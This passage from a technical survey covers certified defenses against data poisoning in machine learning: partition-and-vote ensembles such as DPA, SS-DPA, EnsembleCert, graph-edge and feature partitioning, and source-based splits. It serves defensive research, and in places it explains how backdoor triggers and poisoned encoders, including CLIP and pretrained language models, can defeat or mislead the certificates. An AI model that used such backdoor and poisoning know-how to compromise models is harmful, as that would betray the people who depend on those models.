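Knowledge of the hash may matter more beyond the certified range. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet against backdoor attacks far larger than the certificates cover. They added a black square to randomly chosen training images and relabelled them all as one class. With 32 such images and a 16×16 square, the attack worked on 70% of test images against a single model and 23% against an ensemble of 16. With 1,281 images and a one-pixel square, it worked on 67% against a single model and 2% against an ensemble of seven.

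In these tests, though, the poisoned images fell into the parts at random. An attacker needs about nine models to overturn a unanimous vote of 16, and placing all 32 images with those nine would give each an average of 3.6 poisoned images instead of two. When one or two models decide a close vote, the attacker could give all 32 images to those models. The defense may therefore protect less than measured against an attacker who knows the hash.

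The certificate is also pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can choose a different attack for each test image. Chen and colleagues instead calculate how many predictions a single attack can change. Suppose six models classify two photographs of trucks, and "truck" loses ties. On the first photograph, models 1, 2 and 3 vote "truck" and the others choose three different classes. On the second, models 4, 5 and 6 vote "truck" and the others choose three different classes. One poisoned example can overturn either prediction but not both, because it reaches only one model. Certifying each photograph separately therefore guarantees neither prediction against one poisoned example, although the joint calculation shows that at least one must survive.

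Finding the worst attack on a whole test set is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into small groups, find the worst attack on each, and add up the results. The total may be higher than the damage the worst single attack could do, but it is never lower.

### Comparison with random subsets

Levine and Feizi's comparison of disjoint parts with random samples, for 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, rests on a short calculation. The probability that a random sample contains at least one flipped label is

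$$1-\binom{59{,}800}{50}\Big/\binom{60{,}000}{50}\approx 0.154$$

With disjoint parts, the share of affected models is at most 200 of 1,200, or 0.167. A prediction is safe if its lead exceeds twice the share of affected models, so the lead must exceed about 31% of the votes with random samples and about 33% with disjoint parts.

A secret hash would also give 0.154 on average, since 200 flips thrown at random into 1,200 parts reach about 184 of them. The remaining 0.013 comes from the defender's assumption that no two flips share a part. The gap widens as the attack grows. When there are half as many flips as parts, random samples have a share of about 0.39, against 0.5 for disjoint parts.

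This calculation assumes an unlimited number of randomly trained models. With a limited number, the defender has to estimate the vote shares and allow an additional safety margin. The Finite Aggregation paper compares published results on CIFAR-10. DPA certified more than 46% of test images as correct against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. Two methods based on random samples certified less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20, although they defend against a somewhat broader range of attacks. Their certificates also have an error rate of 0.1%, and the errors accumulate as the deployed system classifies more inputs.

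A defender could avoid the estimate by drawing the random samples once, keeping them, and counting exactly which models use which example. Some examples would then influence far more models than others. If 1,200 models each draw 50 of 60,000 examples, each example goes to one model on average, but about 36 examples would go to six or more models and more than a third would go to none. An attacker who can edit existing examples would start with the most used ones.

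Chen and colleagues replace the random draws with hashing to remove this weakness. If one split provides too few models, they use several hash functions, each of which splits the whole data set again. For 150 models that each train on 1/50 of the data, three functions make 50 parts each, so every example reaches exactly three models.

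## Sorting and learned features when some data is trusted

A content hash works without any trusted data, but many defenders have some. For example, a hospital may take its own X-rays and send them to outside readers for labelling. The threat model here assumes that an attacker among the readers can flip a limited number of labels but cannot add, remove or alter an image. The images without their labels are therefore trusted data, and under the general theorem the partition rule and every base classifier can use all of them.

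### Semi-Supervised DPA

Levine and Feizi designed a second version of DPA for this threat model, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA). The defender sorts the images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assigns the image at position $j$ to part $j \bmod k$. This is safe here because the attacker cannot add or remove images, which would shift the positions of the others.

Each base classifier receives the labels of its own part together with all the images, including those whose labels went to other parts. If $X$ is the set of all images and $P_i$ is the set of labelled examples in part $i$, then

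$$f_i(x)=f(X,\,P_i,\,x)$$

Flipping a label changes one $P_i$ and leaves $X$ unchanged, so it can change at most one vote. The certificate uses DPA's formula, with the radius measured in flipped labels.

Many semi-supervised methods, which learn from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples, process all the unlabelled data while training each classifier, so training 1,000 classifiers would mean repeating that work 1,000 times. Levine and Feizi use the unlabelled images once, to train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features) describing what it shows. For MNIST they chose RotNet, which learns by predicting the angle of a rotated image. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they chose SimCLR, which learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. The base classifiers then train on these shared features, and with SimCLR each is only a linear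 classifier.

The table compares SS-DPA with ordinary DPA. Levine and Feizi's hash ignores labels, so each DPA median also holds for the same number of label flips, which makes the two columns comparable.

| Data set | k | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model, DPA | Accuracy of one model, SS-DPA | Accuracy of the vote, SS-DPA | Median, DPA | Median, SS-DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 89.06% | 90.89% | 9 | 25 |
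| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 86.25% | 90.33% | 5 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 75.83% | 89.02% | none | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 784 | 73.94% | 96.35% | 97.09% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 392 | 35.64% | 94.96% | 96.76% | 4 | 50 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 80.77% | 95.62% | 448 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 57.65% | 93.90% | 509 | 645 |

On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 50 labels is right about three times as often with SimCLR features as when it learns from the pixels of 50 images. With 50 models, the median certificate reaches the maximum of 25, so the models vote unanimously on at least half of the test images. With 1,000 models, the median is 392, and the vote is still right on 89% of images. Learned features help much less on MNIST, because a network can already learn a lot about digits from 50 raw images. The best earlier certificate against label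 flips, by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), covered a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

These certificates do not cover inserted images. The encoder trains on every image, so one new image may change the features that all k models use, and the black-box count therefore treats all k votes as changed. A defender who takes both labels and images from the same untrusted website has to fall back on DPA, with its median certificate of nine.

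On graphs, where labels are scarce, trusted inputs also help by making it possible to generate extra labels within each part. Gosch and colleagues study Cora-ML, a citation network whose papers fall into seven classes. Splitting its training labels into 281 parts leaves about four per part. Even with 80 parts, the vote's accuracy falls close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single network trained on all the labels. To generate extra labels, they spread each part's labels along the graph's connections, train a network on the result, and add its most confident predictions as labels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also describes a scheme that splits only the labels and has each model treat the remaining examples as unlabelled.

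### How much sorting gains over hashing

SS-DPA doesn't need sorting. It can instead use a hash that ignores the label, and Levine and Feizi tested that version with the same features. Dealing images from a sorted list produces parts that differ in size by at most one image. Learning curves are usually convex, so equal parts should give better models on average.

| Data set | k | Median, hash | Median, sort | Accuracy of one model, hash | Accuracy of one model, sort |
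|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 460 | 485 | 78.64% | 80.77% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 606 | 645 | 55.04% | 57.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 387 | 392 | 75.35% | 75.83% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 174 | 176 | 83.07% | 83.60% |

In the five other experiments, all with fewer parts, the medians were identical. Sorting therefore raises the median by about 5% to 6% on MNIST and around 1% on the other two data sets when the parts are small. It did not improve accuracy without an attack. Hashing was more accurate in seven of the nine experiments, though never by more than 0.12 percentage points. Levine and Feizi suggest that models trained on sorted parts may make more similar mistakes.

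Uneven part sizes explain only some of the difference. MNIST with 1,200 parts and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 both average 50 images per part, yet hashing lowers base accuracy by 2.13 points on MNIST and 0.48 on CIFAR-10. Uneven sizes reduce accuracy more on MNIST because its learning curve is steeper. But the approximation $b(b+1)/2m$ for the relative increase in error, with $b$ estimated from the accuracies in the first table, predicts a loss of only about 0.3 points on MNIST.

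Sorting may also help by mixing the data more evenly. Neighboring images in the sorted list begin with similar pixels, and dealing sends them to different parts, so each part gets a more representative sample than a hash would give it. Levine and Feizi did not test this, but it would also fit their suggestion that the models' mistakes become more alike.

### One label per model

If trusted inputs make the task easy enough, a base classifier can learn it from a single label. Levine and Feizi tested this on the 13,007 MNIST training images of the digits 1 and 7, setting k to 13,007 so that each part held one labelled image.

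K-means first splits all the images into two clusters without using labels. Each base classifier is trained on one image. It gives a test image the same label as its training image if the two are in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The vote therefore only decides which cluster to call "1" and which to call "7", so every test image has the same vote margin and certificate.

The certificate covers 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels, which implies a vote of 12,456 to 551. No method that learns the names from these labels could withstand much more, because once half of them are wrong, nothing in the data shows which name belongs to which cluster. Accuracy is 95.5%, and every correct prediction has the full certificate. On the same task, Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 94.5% accuracy without an attack, but less than 70% certified accuracy at 2,000 flips.

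The result depends on the 1s and 7s forming two clean clusters. A 7 that falls among the 1s is always misclassified, however many labels are correct. Photographs of cats and dogs would probably not separate this way in raw pixels, though they might in the features of a good encoder. Only the learning method uses the clusters, so the partition rule could be any rule that puts one image in each part.

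### Learned partition rules

The partition rule itself could also use clusters or learned features. Gosch and colleagues' theorem permits a rule $h(\mathcal{T},o)$ that uses trusted data, so a defender may compute an image's features with a frozen encoder and choose its part by comparing them with cluster centres. The encoder and the centres must come from trusted data, because an attacker can shift centres fitted to poisoned data and so move clean images to different parts.

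Searches of arXiv and the web found no certified poisoning defense whose partition rule is learned or clustered. One may exist, perhaps in research on machine unlearning, which also splits data among models so that deleting an item requires retraining only one. Without measurements, the value of such a rule has to be judged from the theorem and arithmetic.

Suppose a defender has 50,000 images in ten equal clusters and wants k = 50 models. One design splits each cluster into five parts and trains one model on each part, so each model gets 1,000 images from a single cluster. For a given test image, only the five models from its cluster were trained on relevant data. If all five agree, the margin is five, so the certificate is at most two.

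The other 45 models must abstain, or their votes may make the prediction wrong. If the clusters matched the ten classes exactly, each specialist would be trained on only one class and would always vote for it. Every test image would then get five votes for each class, and the tie rule would always choose the class with the smallest index.

The defender could instead spread every cluster evenly over all 50 parts. Each model still trains on 1,000 images, now with about 100 from each cluster. All 50 models can classify any test image, and the ceiling remains 25.

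The specialists would have the same ceiling if each cluster had 50 parts of its own, making 500 in total. Each specialist would then train on 100 images, while a model in the evenly spread design trains on 100 images from the relevant cluster plus 900 from the others. The specialists can therefore do better only if those 900 extra images make a model worse at the task, for example because a small model has too little capacity for all ten clusters.

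Specialists confine an attack to the cluster it poisons, so a thousand poisoned images in the truck cluster have no effect on the prediction for a bird. This matters little against an attacker who can write any content, because they will create images that land in the bird cluster. It could matter if the attacker is limited in some other way, such as being able to reach only one kind of data.

When the images are trusted, the defender can spread the clusters evenly by sorting the images by cluster, then by pixels, and dealing them out as in SS-DPA. The benefit grows as the parts shrink. With 1,000 parts, a cluster of 5,000 images supplies five images to each part. Hashing would also supply five on average, but about seven of the 1,000 parts would get none. With ten clusters, roughly 6% or 7% of the models would train on no images from at least one cluster.

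If the attacker can insert images, exact balance is no longer possible, because assigning each cluster's images to partitions in turn would make an image's partition depend on how many others came before it. The defender could hash the images within each cluster, but a good hash of the whole data set already spreads every cluster about as evenly. Clustering by learned features therefore helps little against insertions.

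Features could still be useful against near-duplicates, which a content hash scatters over many parts. The defender could fix 5,000 centres from trusted data, assign each image to its nearest centre, and hash that centre's number to choose one of 50 parts. Twenty nearly identical frames from one video would usually share a centre, so together they could change only one vote. The ordinary certificate would still hold because each image goes to only one part. The defender could also certify that an attacker who inserts any number of images assigned to only ten centres can change at most ten votes.

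An attacker who knows the encoder can still alter each frame until it is assigned to a different centre, and the second certificate then adds nothing to the first. The parts would also be less equal in size, and each model would train on less varied data. Experiments would be needed to show whether the models would lose much accuracy.

### Trust in shared encoders

SS-DPA relies on a trusted encoder, so its certificate does not cover changes to the data used to train that encoder. The same limit applies to any ensemble whose models all start from one pretrained network.

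An attacker who poisons the encoder can weaken the vote or get a wrong answer certified. Suppose the encoder contains a backdoor that gives any image with a small yellow square the features of a speed-limit sign. All 50 models receive those features and probably vote for the speed limit. The defender sees a unanimous vote and computes a certificate of 25 for the attacker's answer. The certificate is correct about label flips, because 25 flips would not change the prediction.

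Many widely used encoders are trained on data that nobody has checked, including CLIP, a family of models that learn from pairs of images and captions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that CLIP models are vulnerable to poisoning and backdoor attacks because their training pairs come from the internet in huge numbers. Pretrained language models raise the same concern. The 20-model ensemble in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* splits the preference data used for tuning, so its guarantee covers that data but not the data used for pretraining.

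A trustworthy encoder, though, helps against insertions as well as label flips. In Levine and Feizi's hashing experiment on CIFAR-10, the median certificate with 1,000 parts was 387 label flips. The hash ignored labels, and only the encoder depended on images in other parts. If the defender had trained an equally good encoder on separate, trusted photographs, the same votes would have certified 387 insertions or removals, whereas DPA without an encoder certified nine at best. Good features also reduce the number of examples a model needs, so Wang and Feizi's rule of thumb allows a larger k.

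Research on few-shot classification, in which a model learns new classes from a handful of labelled examples, follows this approach. *FCert* (2024) builds certificates for it on top of pretrained models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also uses text features and reports 96% certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot image benchmark, at a poisoning size of three. This is a relative improvement of 33% over FCert and 60% over DPA, which implies certified accuracies of about 72% for FCert and 60% for DPA. The guarantees cover only the few labelled examples, so the pretraining data, which may include millions of items, must still be trusted.

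A defender who doubts any single encoder could use several. Suppose five organisations have trained encoders on separate data, and the defender builds ten of the 50 models on each. One poisoned encoder can then change at most ten votes, so the spread is ten for encoders and one for labels. A unanimous vote withstands two poisoned encoders, and five flipped labels as well if the winner also wins ties. This works only if the encoders have separate training data, because five encoders trained on overlapping copies of the web could all be affected by the same poisoned data.

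### Counting the flips each model withstands

SS-DPA's certificate still treats each model as a black box and assumes that one flipped label can change its vote. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, is a method for replacing this assumption.

For every base classifier $i$ and every class $c$, they compute $\rho_i^c$, the smallest number of label flips within part $i$ that would make the model vote for $c$. They then look for the cheapest attack on the ensemble as a whole. Let $c^*$ be the winning class, $c'$ a rival, and $d$ the winner's lead over that rival. The attacker has a few sensible options for each model:

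| The model now votes for | Option | Cost in flips | Votes taken off the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| the winner | switch it to the rival | $\rho_i^{c'}$ | 2 |
| the winner | switch it to whichever class is cheapest | the smallest $\rho_i^{c}$ | 1 |
| a third class | switch it to the rival | $\rho_i^{c'}$ | 1 |
| any class | leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

The attacker needs to cut the winner's lead by $d$ votes, or $d+1$ if the winner would win a tie, using the fewest total flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items with different values and weights to get the best total, but the attacker must pick exactly one option per model. Suppose "cat" leads "dog", and turning a "cat" model into a "dog" model takes ten flips while turning it into a "bird" model takes three. The first change cuts the lead by two votes, at five flips per vote, and the second cuts it by one vote,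 at three flips. The second uses fewer flips per vote, but the attacker may run out of models before such changes close the gap.

Trying every combination would take time exponential in the number of models, while the knapsack version takes time proportional to $k^2$ for each rival class. It is simpler than the original problem because it only requires the rival to pass the winner, even if a third class has overtaken both. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the final answer, since if a third class came out on top, the attacker would have succeeded with fewer changes to the training data by targeting that class. The certificate is one less than the smallest number of changes needed for any rival. If every $\rho_i^c$ were 1, it would equal SS-DPA's certificate.

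The difficult step is finding the numbers $\rho_i^c$, because no efficient exact method exists for ordinary networks. The main experiments therefore use infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a kernel method, a simpler kind of model. When such a network classifies a test image, it gives each training image a weight that depends on how the two images relate, then picks the class whose training images have the largest total weight. With regression, the weights never depend on the labels. With a support vector machine, the same holds if the regularization, which limits how closely the model fits its data, is strong enough.

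With the weights fixed, the worst attack on a two-class model is to flip the most influential labels first. Suppose four images labelled "cat" have weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, and two labelled "dog" have weight 3 each. "Cat" leads by 14 to 6, but flipping the heaviest cat label is enough to put "dog" ahead by 11 to 9. If seven cat images and three dog images all had weight 1, "cat" would lead by 7 to 3, and an attacker would need three flips to put "dog" ahead. With more than two classes, the minimum number of flips needed to reach a chosen target class is NP-hard to compute. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a lower bound on this number, which keeps the certificate valid. In their experiments, it nearly always equalled an upper bound.

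The results depend heavily on strong regularization, which makes the weights more even. The CIFAR-10 medians of 219 flips for ten models and 173 for 1,000, a 26.5% advantage, come from runs with the regularization parameter λ set to 100. If the ten models vote almost unanimously, an attacker would have to turn about five of them, at roughly 40 flips each. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, 12 models certified 356 flips and 1,200 certified 82. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median instead grew almost in proportion to the number of models. The trend reversed between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

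The 26.5% figure comes from comparing two ensembles of the same heavily regularized networks, so it doesn't show that ten partitions are best for CIFAR-10. SS-DPA reached a median of 392 with 1,000 ordinary linear classifiers, using SimCLR features from the same pretrained encoder. The comparison slightly favors EnsembleCert, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over only the correctly classified images, while Levine and Feizi use all test images. Networks that suit small ensembles may work poorly in large ones.

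In some cases, a single model trained on all the data can be certified against more label flips than a vote among models trained on less data. On the task of telling 1 from 7, a single regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble, with ten models, had dropped to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine still certified some images at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while SS-DPA certifies none beyond 500.

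The calculation is slow, though, taking about five seconds per CIFAR-10 test image with 50 models and almost two minutes with 500. The black-box certificate only requires counting the votes.

The guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, the certificate is an approximation, and the difference from the idealised network shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried finite linear networks, using the method of *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which bounds how far poisoned data could push a model's parameters during training. They raised the number of flips one at a time until the bound no longer guaranteed the model's vote. This improved on SS-DPA's certificate, but it took so much computation that they tested only a few partitions.

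EnsembleCert uses the same encoders as SS-DPA, so it needs the same trusted images. In principle, the knapsack step would also work for altered images, where $\rho_i^c$ is the number of images in a part that the attacker must alter. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call computing those numbers efficiently an open challenge.

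## Partitioning edges, features and sources

A certificate is measured in whatever units the partition rule distributes among the models. These can be whole examples or labels, but attackers often work in other units. Someone who buys links to a website adds edges to a graph, a hijacked sensor corrupts one column of a table, and a spammer posts thousands of items from one account. The defender can partition the data by edge, column or account so that each one affects only one model's vote. The certificate is still calculated from the votes in the same way, but the models may no longer learn well from data divided like this.

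### Edges and labels of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In the citation network Cora-ML, the nodes are 2,810 papers, each with a list of numerical features, and the edges are 7,981 citations. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, so a few added or deleted edges can change what the GNN learns.

Gosch and colleagues assign the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ by computing

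$$h(X_i\,\|\,X_j)+h(X_j\,\|\,X_i)$$

where $X_i$ is the feature list of node $i$, $\|$ joins two lists end to end, and $h$ is MD5. Adding the two orders gives the same number whichever node comes first. A label goes to the part given by $h(X_v)$, the hash of its own node's features. Adding or deleting an edge counts as one change, redirecting an edge counts as two, and flipping a label counts as one. When the attacker may do all of these, the counts add up, so a lead of 20 votes covers, for example, six flipped labels and four added edges.

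If the attacker can change only edges, each model receives all the features and labels but only its own share of the edges. It also uses only those edges when it classifies a node. The certificate therefore covers edges that the attacker attaches to the test node.

Partitioning edges is difficult because graphs have few of them to divide among the models. With 50 parts, each Cora-ML model gets about 160 citations, which connect at most 320 papers. Nearly nine in ten papers then have no neighbours, and a GNN can learn from those papers only through their own features.

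A multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that reads only a node's own features, cannot be affected by attacks on edges. On Cora-ML, it classifies 74.0% of the test papers correctly, while a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN, reaches 78.8% when it trains on the intact graph. An edge certificate is therefore useful on this dataset only where certified accuracy exceeds 74%. Under plain partitioning, the ensemble's accuracy falls below the MLP's even without an attack once k passes about 30. On CiteSeer, another citation network, the MLP beats the GCN by 70.4% to 67.5%, so a defender who would otherwise use a GCN could drop the edges.

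### Repairing sparse parts

The shortage of labels can be reduced by generating extra ones inside each part, as the previous section described. With 80 parts, a Cora-ML model starts with about ten labels, too few to train a network that predicts the others well. Gosch and colleagues therefore get better results by first spreading the labels along the edges, which requires no training, than by starting with a network's predictions. Each step adds 50 labels per class. Adding ten or fewer helped little, and adding 600 or more introduced too many wrong ones.

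For edges, they train a GNN on the part's few real edges and record its prediction and confidence for every node. They then add synthetic edges between the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently places in the same class, and train a second GNN on the enlarged graph. The synthetic edges in a part depend only on that part's real edges and on trusted data, so the proof still holds.

These repairs allow many more parts. With 800 edge parts, the certificate can cover at most 400 changed edges, or 5% of those in Cora-ML. Accuracy without an attack generally returns to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy falls more slowly as the attack grows. In one comparison of three kinds of GNN, accuracy without an attack rose to around 80% for the label defense, 76% for the edge defense, and 67% for the defense that covers both.

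For label flips, Gosch and colleagues also compared their ensemble with LabelCert, an exact method for infinitely wide networks that works only on small two-class problems. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, the ensemble certified 66.5% of test nodes against flips of 5% of the labels, and LabelCert certified 68.7%. At 10%, the ensemble certified 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%. The ensemble's result at 5% varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so it is hard to tell which method did better there.

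The joint defense needs a large graph. On the small citation networks, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten parts, which certified almost nothing against even one changed label or edge. On PubMed, which has 19,717 papers, they could use 200 or more.

The edge results do not show how much the real edges contribute. With 800 parts, each Cora-ML model has about ten real citations. It can have up to 20 times as many synthetic edges as the original graph has edges, or about 160,000. The network that proposes them is almost an MLP, because the GCN in these experiments is identical to an MLP when it has no edges. A defender could therefore let an MLP propose all the edges and use none of the real ones. That model would withstand any attack on the edges without a vote. Gosch and colleagues compare their ensemble with a plain MLP, which does not show whether the ensemble would beat this alternative.

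Both repairs also assume that neighbouring nodes usually belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, they began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and they worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a citation network related to Cora-ML, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. In a network where edges mostly join different kinds of node, such as buyers and sellers, the synthetic edges would mislead the models.

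Training time also limits the edge defense. On ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers, training one part took 68 seconds when the method added as many synthetic edges as there were real ones. At that rate, 800 parts would take about 15 hours on one graphics card, and the method usually adds several times more synthetic edges than that.

### Dividing a graph by edge or by node

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* describes PGNNCert, a defense against an attacker who may change edges, nodes and node features, but not labels. PGNNCert adapts two ways of dividing a graph from *AGNNCert*, which defends against changes to the graph at test time.

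The edge-centric version assigns each edge to one part. An injected node can then affect as many parts as it has edges, so a fake account with 30 friends on a social network may change 30 votes. The node-centric version avoids this by treating each edge as two arrows, one for each direction in which information flows, and putting all the arrows leaving a node into the same part. The node can then influence its neighbours in only one part, however many neighbours it has.

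The table gives the largest number of parts that one action can change, according to PGNNCert's theorems.

| Change to the training graph | Edge-centric | Node-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete one edge between existing nodes | 1 | 2 (1 when classifying whole graphs) |
| Inject or delete an unlabelled node with 30 edges | 30 | 1 |
| Alter the features of a node with 30 edges | 30 | 1 |

The node-centric division is better against fake nodes, but in node classification it is worse against individual edges, because the two arrows of an edge usually belong to different parts.

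Gosch and colleagues argue that the last row holds only when the task is to classify whole graphs, such as molecules, because in node classification every part contains every node. If an attacker alters the features of a labelled training node, every model trains on the altered features, and the black-box count has to treat all k votes as changed.

They also reran the node-centric version with 60 parts on their own data sets, and its certified accuracy against changed edges was below the MLP's on every one. The same comparison would be useful for injected nodes. In PGNNCert's node classification tests, the injected nodes have no training labels, so they would not affect an MLP that learns only from labelled nodes. PGNNCert's node-centric version beat three other certified defenses against injected nodes with five edges each, but unlike such an MLP, all three can be affected by injected nodes.

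The evidence for PGNNCert is stronger for classifying whole graphs, where the structure of each graph carries much of the information. On Proteins, a dataset of protein graphs, certified accuracy against five changed edges was 51.8% for the edge-centric version, 47.4% for the node-centric version and 20.5% for an ensemble trained on random samples. Against ten changed edges, it was 26.0%, 10.2% and zero, in the same order.

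### Input features

A training set is often a table with one row per example and one column per feature. DPA divides the rows. Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), which Hammoudeh and Lowd present in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divides the columns instead. Each model trains on all the rows but uses only its own columns, both in training and when it classifies a new input.

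They give the example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one column. An attacker who takes over a single sensor can change one value in every row and so poison every example. All k parts would change under DPA, but only one would under FPA.

Let $A_{tr}$ be the set of columns that the attacker altered in the training data, and $A_x$ the set altered in the test input. The prediction stays the same as long as

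$$|A_{tr}\cup A_x|\le \left\lfloor\frac{\text{vote margin}}{2}\right\rfloor$$

with the usual correction for ties. Because the formula uses the union, a column that the attacker changes in both places counts once.

Suppose 60 models classify a handwritten digit, and 40 vote "7" while 20 vote "1". If "7" wins ties, the lead of 20 certifies the prediction against changes to any ten pixels. The attacker may change the same ten pixels in every training image and in the test image, or six pixels throughout the training images and four others in the test image. Either way, the changes affect the inputs of at most ten models.

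FPA's single certificate covers poisoning, changes to the test input alone, and backdoors, which combine the two. All of DPA's models read the whole test input, so DPA's certificate covers backdoors only under the extra assumption about triggers that Wang and Feizi point out. FPA doesn't need this assumption if the trigger occupies few enough features.

In return, FPA gives up DPA's protection, because an inserted row adds a value to every column and so may change every model. The basic version also treats the labels as trusted, because all the models share them. A defender who expects both fake examples and hijacked sensors therefore needs more than a split by columns.

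The partition assigns each column to a model only by its position in the table, which the attacker cannot change, so altering a column's values never moves it to another model. Rescaling each column by its own average is also safe under this partition, but not under a split by rows.

### How to group the columns

The certificate is valid for any fixed grouping of the columns, but the grouping affects how well the models predict. Hammoudeh and Lowd advise giving every model a similar amount of useful information and avoiding groups that waste it. By default, they assign columns at random to groups of nearly equal size.

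On images, defenses that partition features do better with a regular pattern than with random grouping. The pattern sends pixel $j$ to model $j \bmod T$, where $T$ is the number of models. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a model learns more from pixels spread across the picture than from a cluster. Spreading also gives each model some of the centre, where the object usually is. The regular pattern raised certified accuracy over random grouping by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. On tables whose columns have no natural order, neither kind of grouping was consistently better.

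Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried giving some columns to several models. This sometimes did slightly better than grouping columns at random, but often did worse than grouping them in a regular pattern. It also makes finding the exact certificate NP-hard.

They suggest choosing the grouping by its performance on validation data, and say that this data need not be clean. The certificate for the chosen grouping remains valid, but it only compares clean and poisoned training data under that grouping. An attacker who can alter the validation data could change which grouping is chosen, and therefore the prediction. Fixing the grouping in advance avoids this problem.

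### What the feature split achieves and loses

The table shows Hammoudeh and Lowd's results at the settings that gave the highest median certificate. It compares them with randomized ablation, which classifies up to 100,000 copies of each input with most features hidden. Randomized ablation's guarantee covers only changes to the test input and holds only with high probability. The number of features per model is the number of columns in the dataset divided by the number of models.

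| Data set | Features | Models | Features per model | Median certificate, FPA | Median certificate, randomized ablation | Accuracy, FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 115 | about 9 | 13 | 10 | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 60 | about 13 | 12 | 10 | 87.2% |
| Weather | 128 columns | 21 | about 6 | 4 | 1 | 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 columns | 21 | about 17 | 3 | 1 | 65.5% |

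Weather and Ames are regression tasks. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true house price.

A CIFAR-10 model that sees only nine pixels recognises little, but a vote of 115 such models classifies 62.4% of the images correctly. With fewer models, FPA reaches 75.0% accuracy at a median certificate of ten pixels, compared with 64.7% for randomized ablation at the same median. FPA also certifies a CIFAR-10 prediction in about seven milliseconds, while randomized ablation takes more than five seconds.

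The image figures rely on a two-round vote, the run-off election, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed for DPA in 2023. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model uses its scores to choose between those two, including models that first voted for another class. Without the second round, those models' votes would not help protect the winner. The run-off raised the median from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from nine to 12 on MNIST. The run-off makes no difference when there are only two classes.

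The guarantees are very large when measured in altered values. With 180 models, FPA certifies 41% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes to any 25 pixel positions. The attacker may change those positions in all 50,000 training images, so the guarantee covers up to 1.25 million altered pixels. Counting altered pixels is a poor way to measure the defense's strength, however, because an attacker who alters one random pixel in each of 1,000 images could reach every model.

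FPA loses information that exists only in combinations of columns. For example, a payment may be suspicious when the card's country differs from the delivery country. Neither column is useful alone, so if they go to different models, neither model can detect the fraud. If both go to the same model, that model can detect it, but it has only one vote among many models that can't.

When the attacker can alter the test input, much of this loss is unavoidable. In the payment example, changing the delivery country turns an honest payment into a suspicious one. A certificate against any single changed column guarantees the same answer for both payments, so one of the answers must be wrong. A prediction can withstand changes to a few features only if the remaining features are enough to determine the answer. The columns of an ordinary table usually have less of this redundancy than neighbouring pixels,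 which probably helps explain why the medians for Weather and Ames are so much smaller.

### Accounts, websites and contributors

A sensor supplies a column, while most other contributors supply rows, often many. If the defender assigns images to parts by hashing their content, someone who uploads 100 slightly different images can reach 100 parts. If the defender hashes the account name instead, all 100 images go to the same part and can change only one vote.

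When the data are partitioned by source, the objects in the general theorem are whole sources, each with everything it has contributed. The size of an attack is the number of sources whose data the attacker changes, and the spread is one. A lead of 20 votes certifies a prediction against ten compromised sources, however much each one posts. Taking over an existing account or opening a new one counts as one change.

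This certificate also covers changes to individual items. Ten altered items come from at most ten accounts, so they can change at most ten votes. Editing an item can change only one vote, rather than the two it could change under a content hash, because the item stays with its account. With equal vote leads, a split by source therefore covers everything that a content hash covers and more. But the leads are unlikely to be equal, because sources differ in size and content. The defender must also know reliably which source each item came from.

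Account numbers assigned in order of registration have the same flaw as row numbers, because one fake account shifts all later ones. Hashing website addresses or names that users choose avoids this.

*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) applies the idea to organisations that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. They can use secure multiparty computation, in which several servers jointly compute a result from encoded pieces of the data that reveal nothing on their own. This privacy protection makes poisoned data hard to find. When the servers trained one model on data from 20 owners, an attacker who controlled a single owner could plant a backdoor that worked every time.

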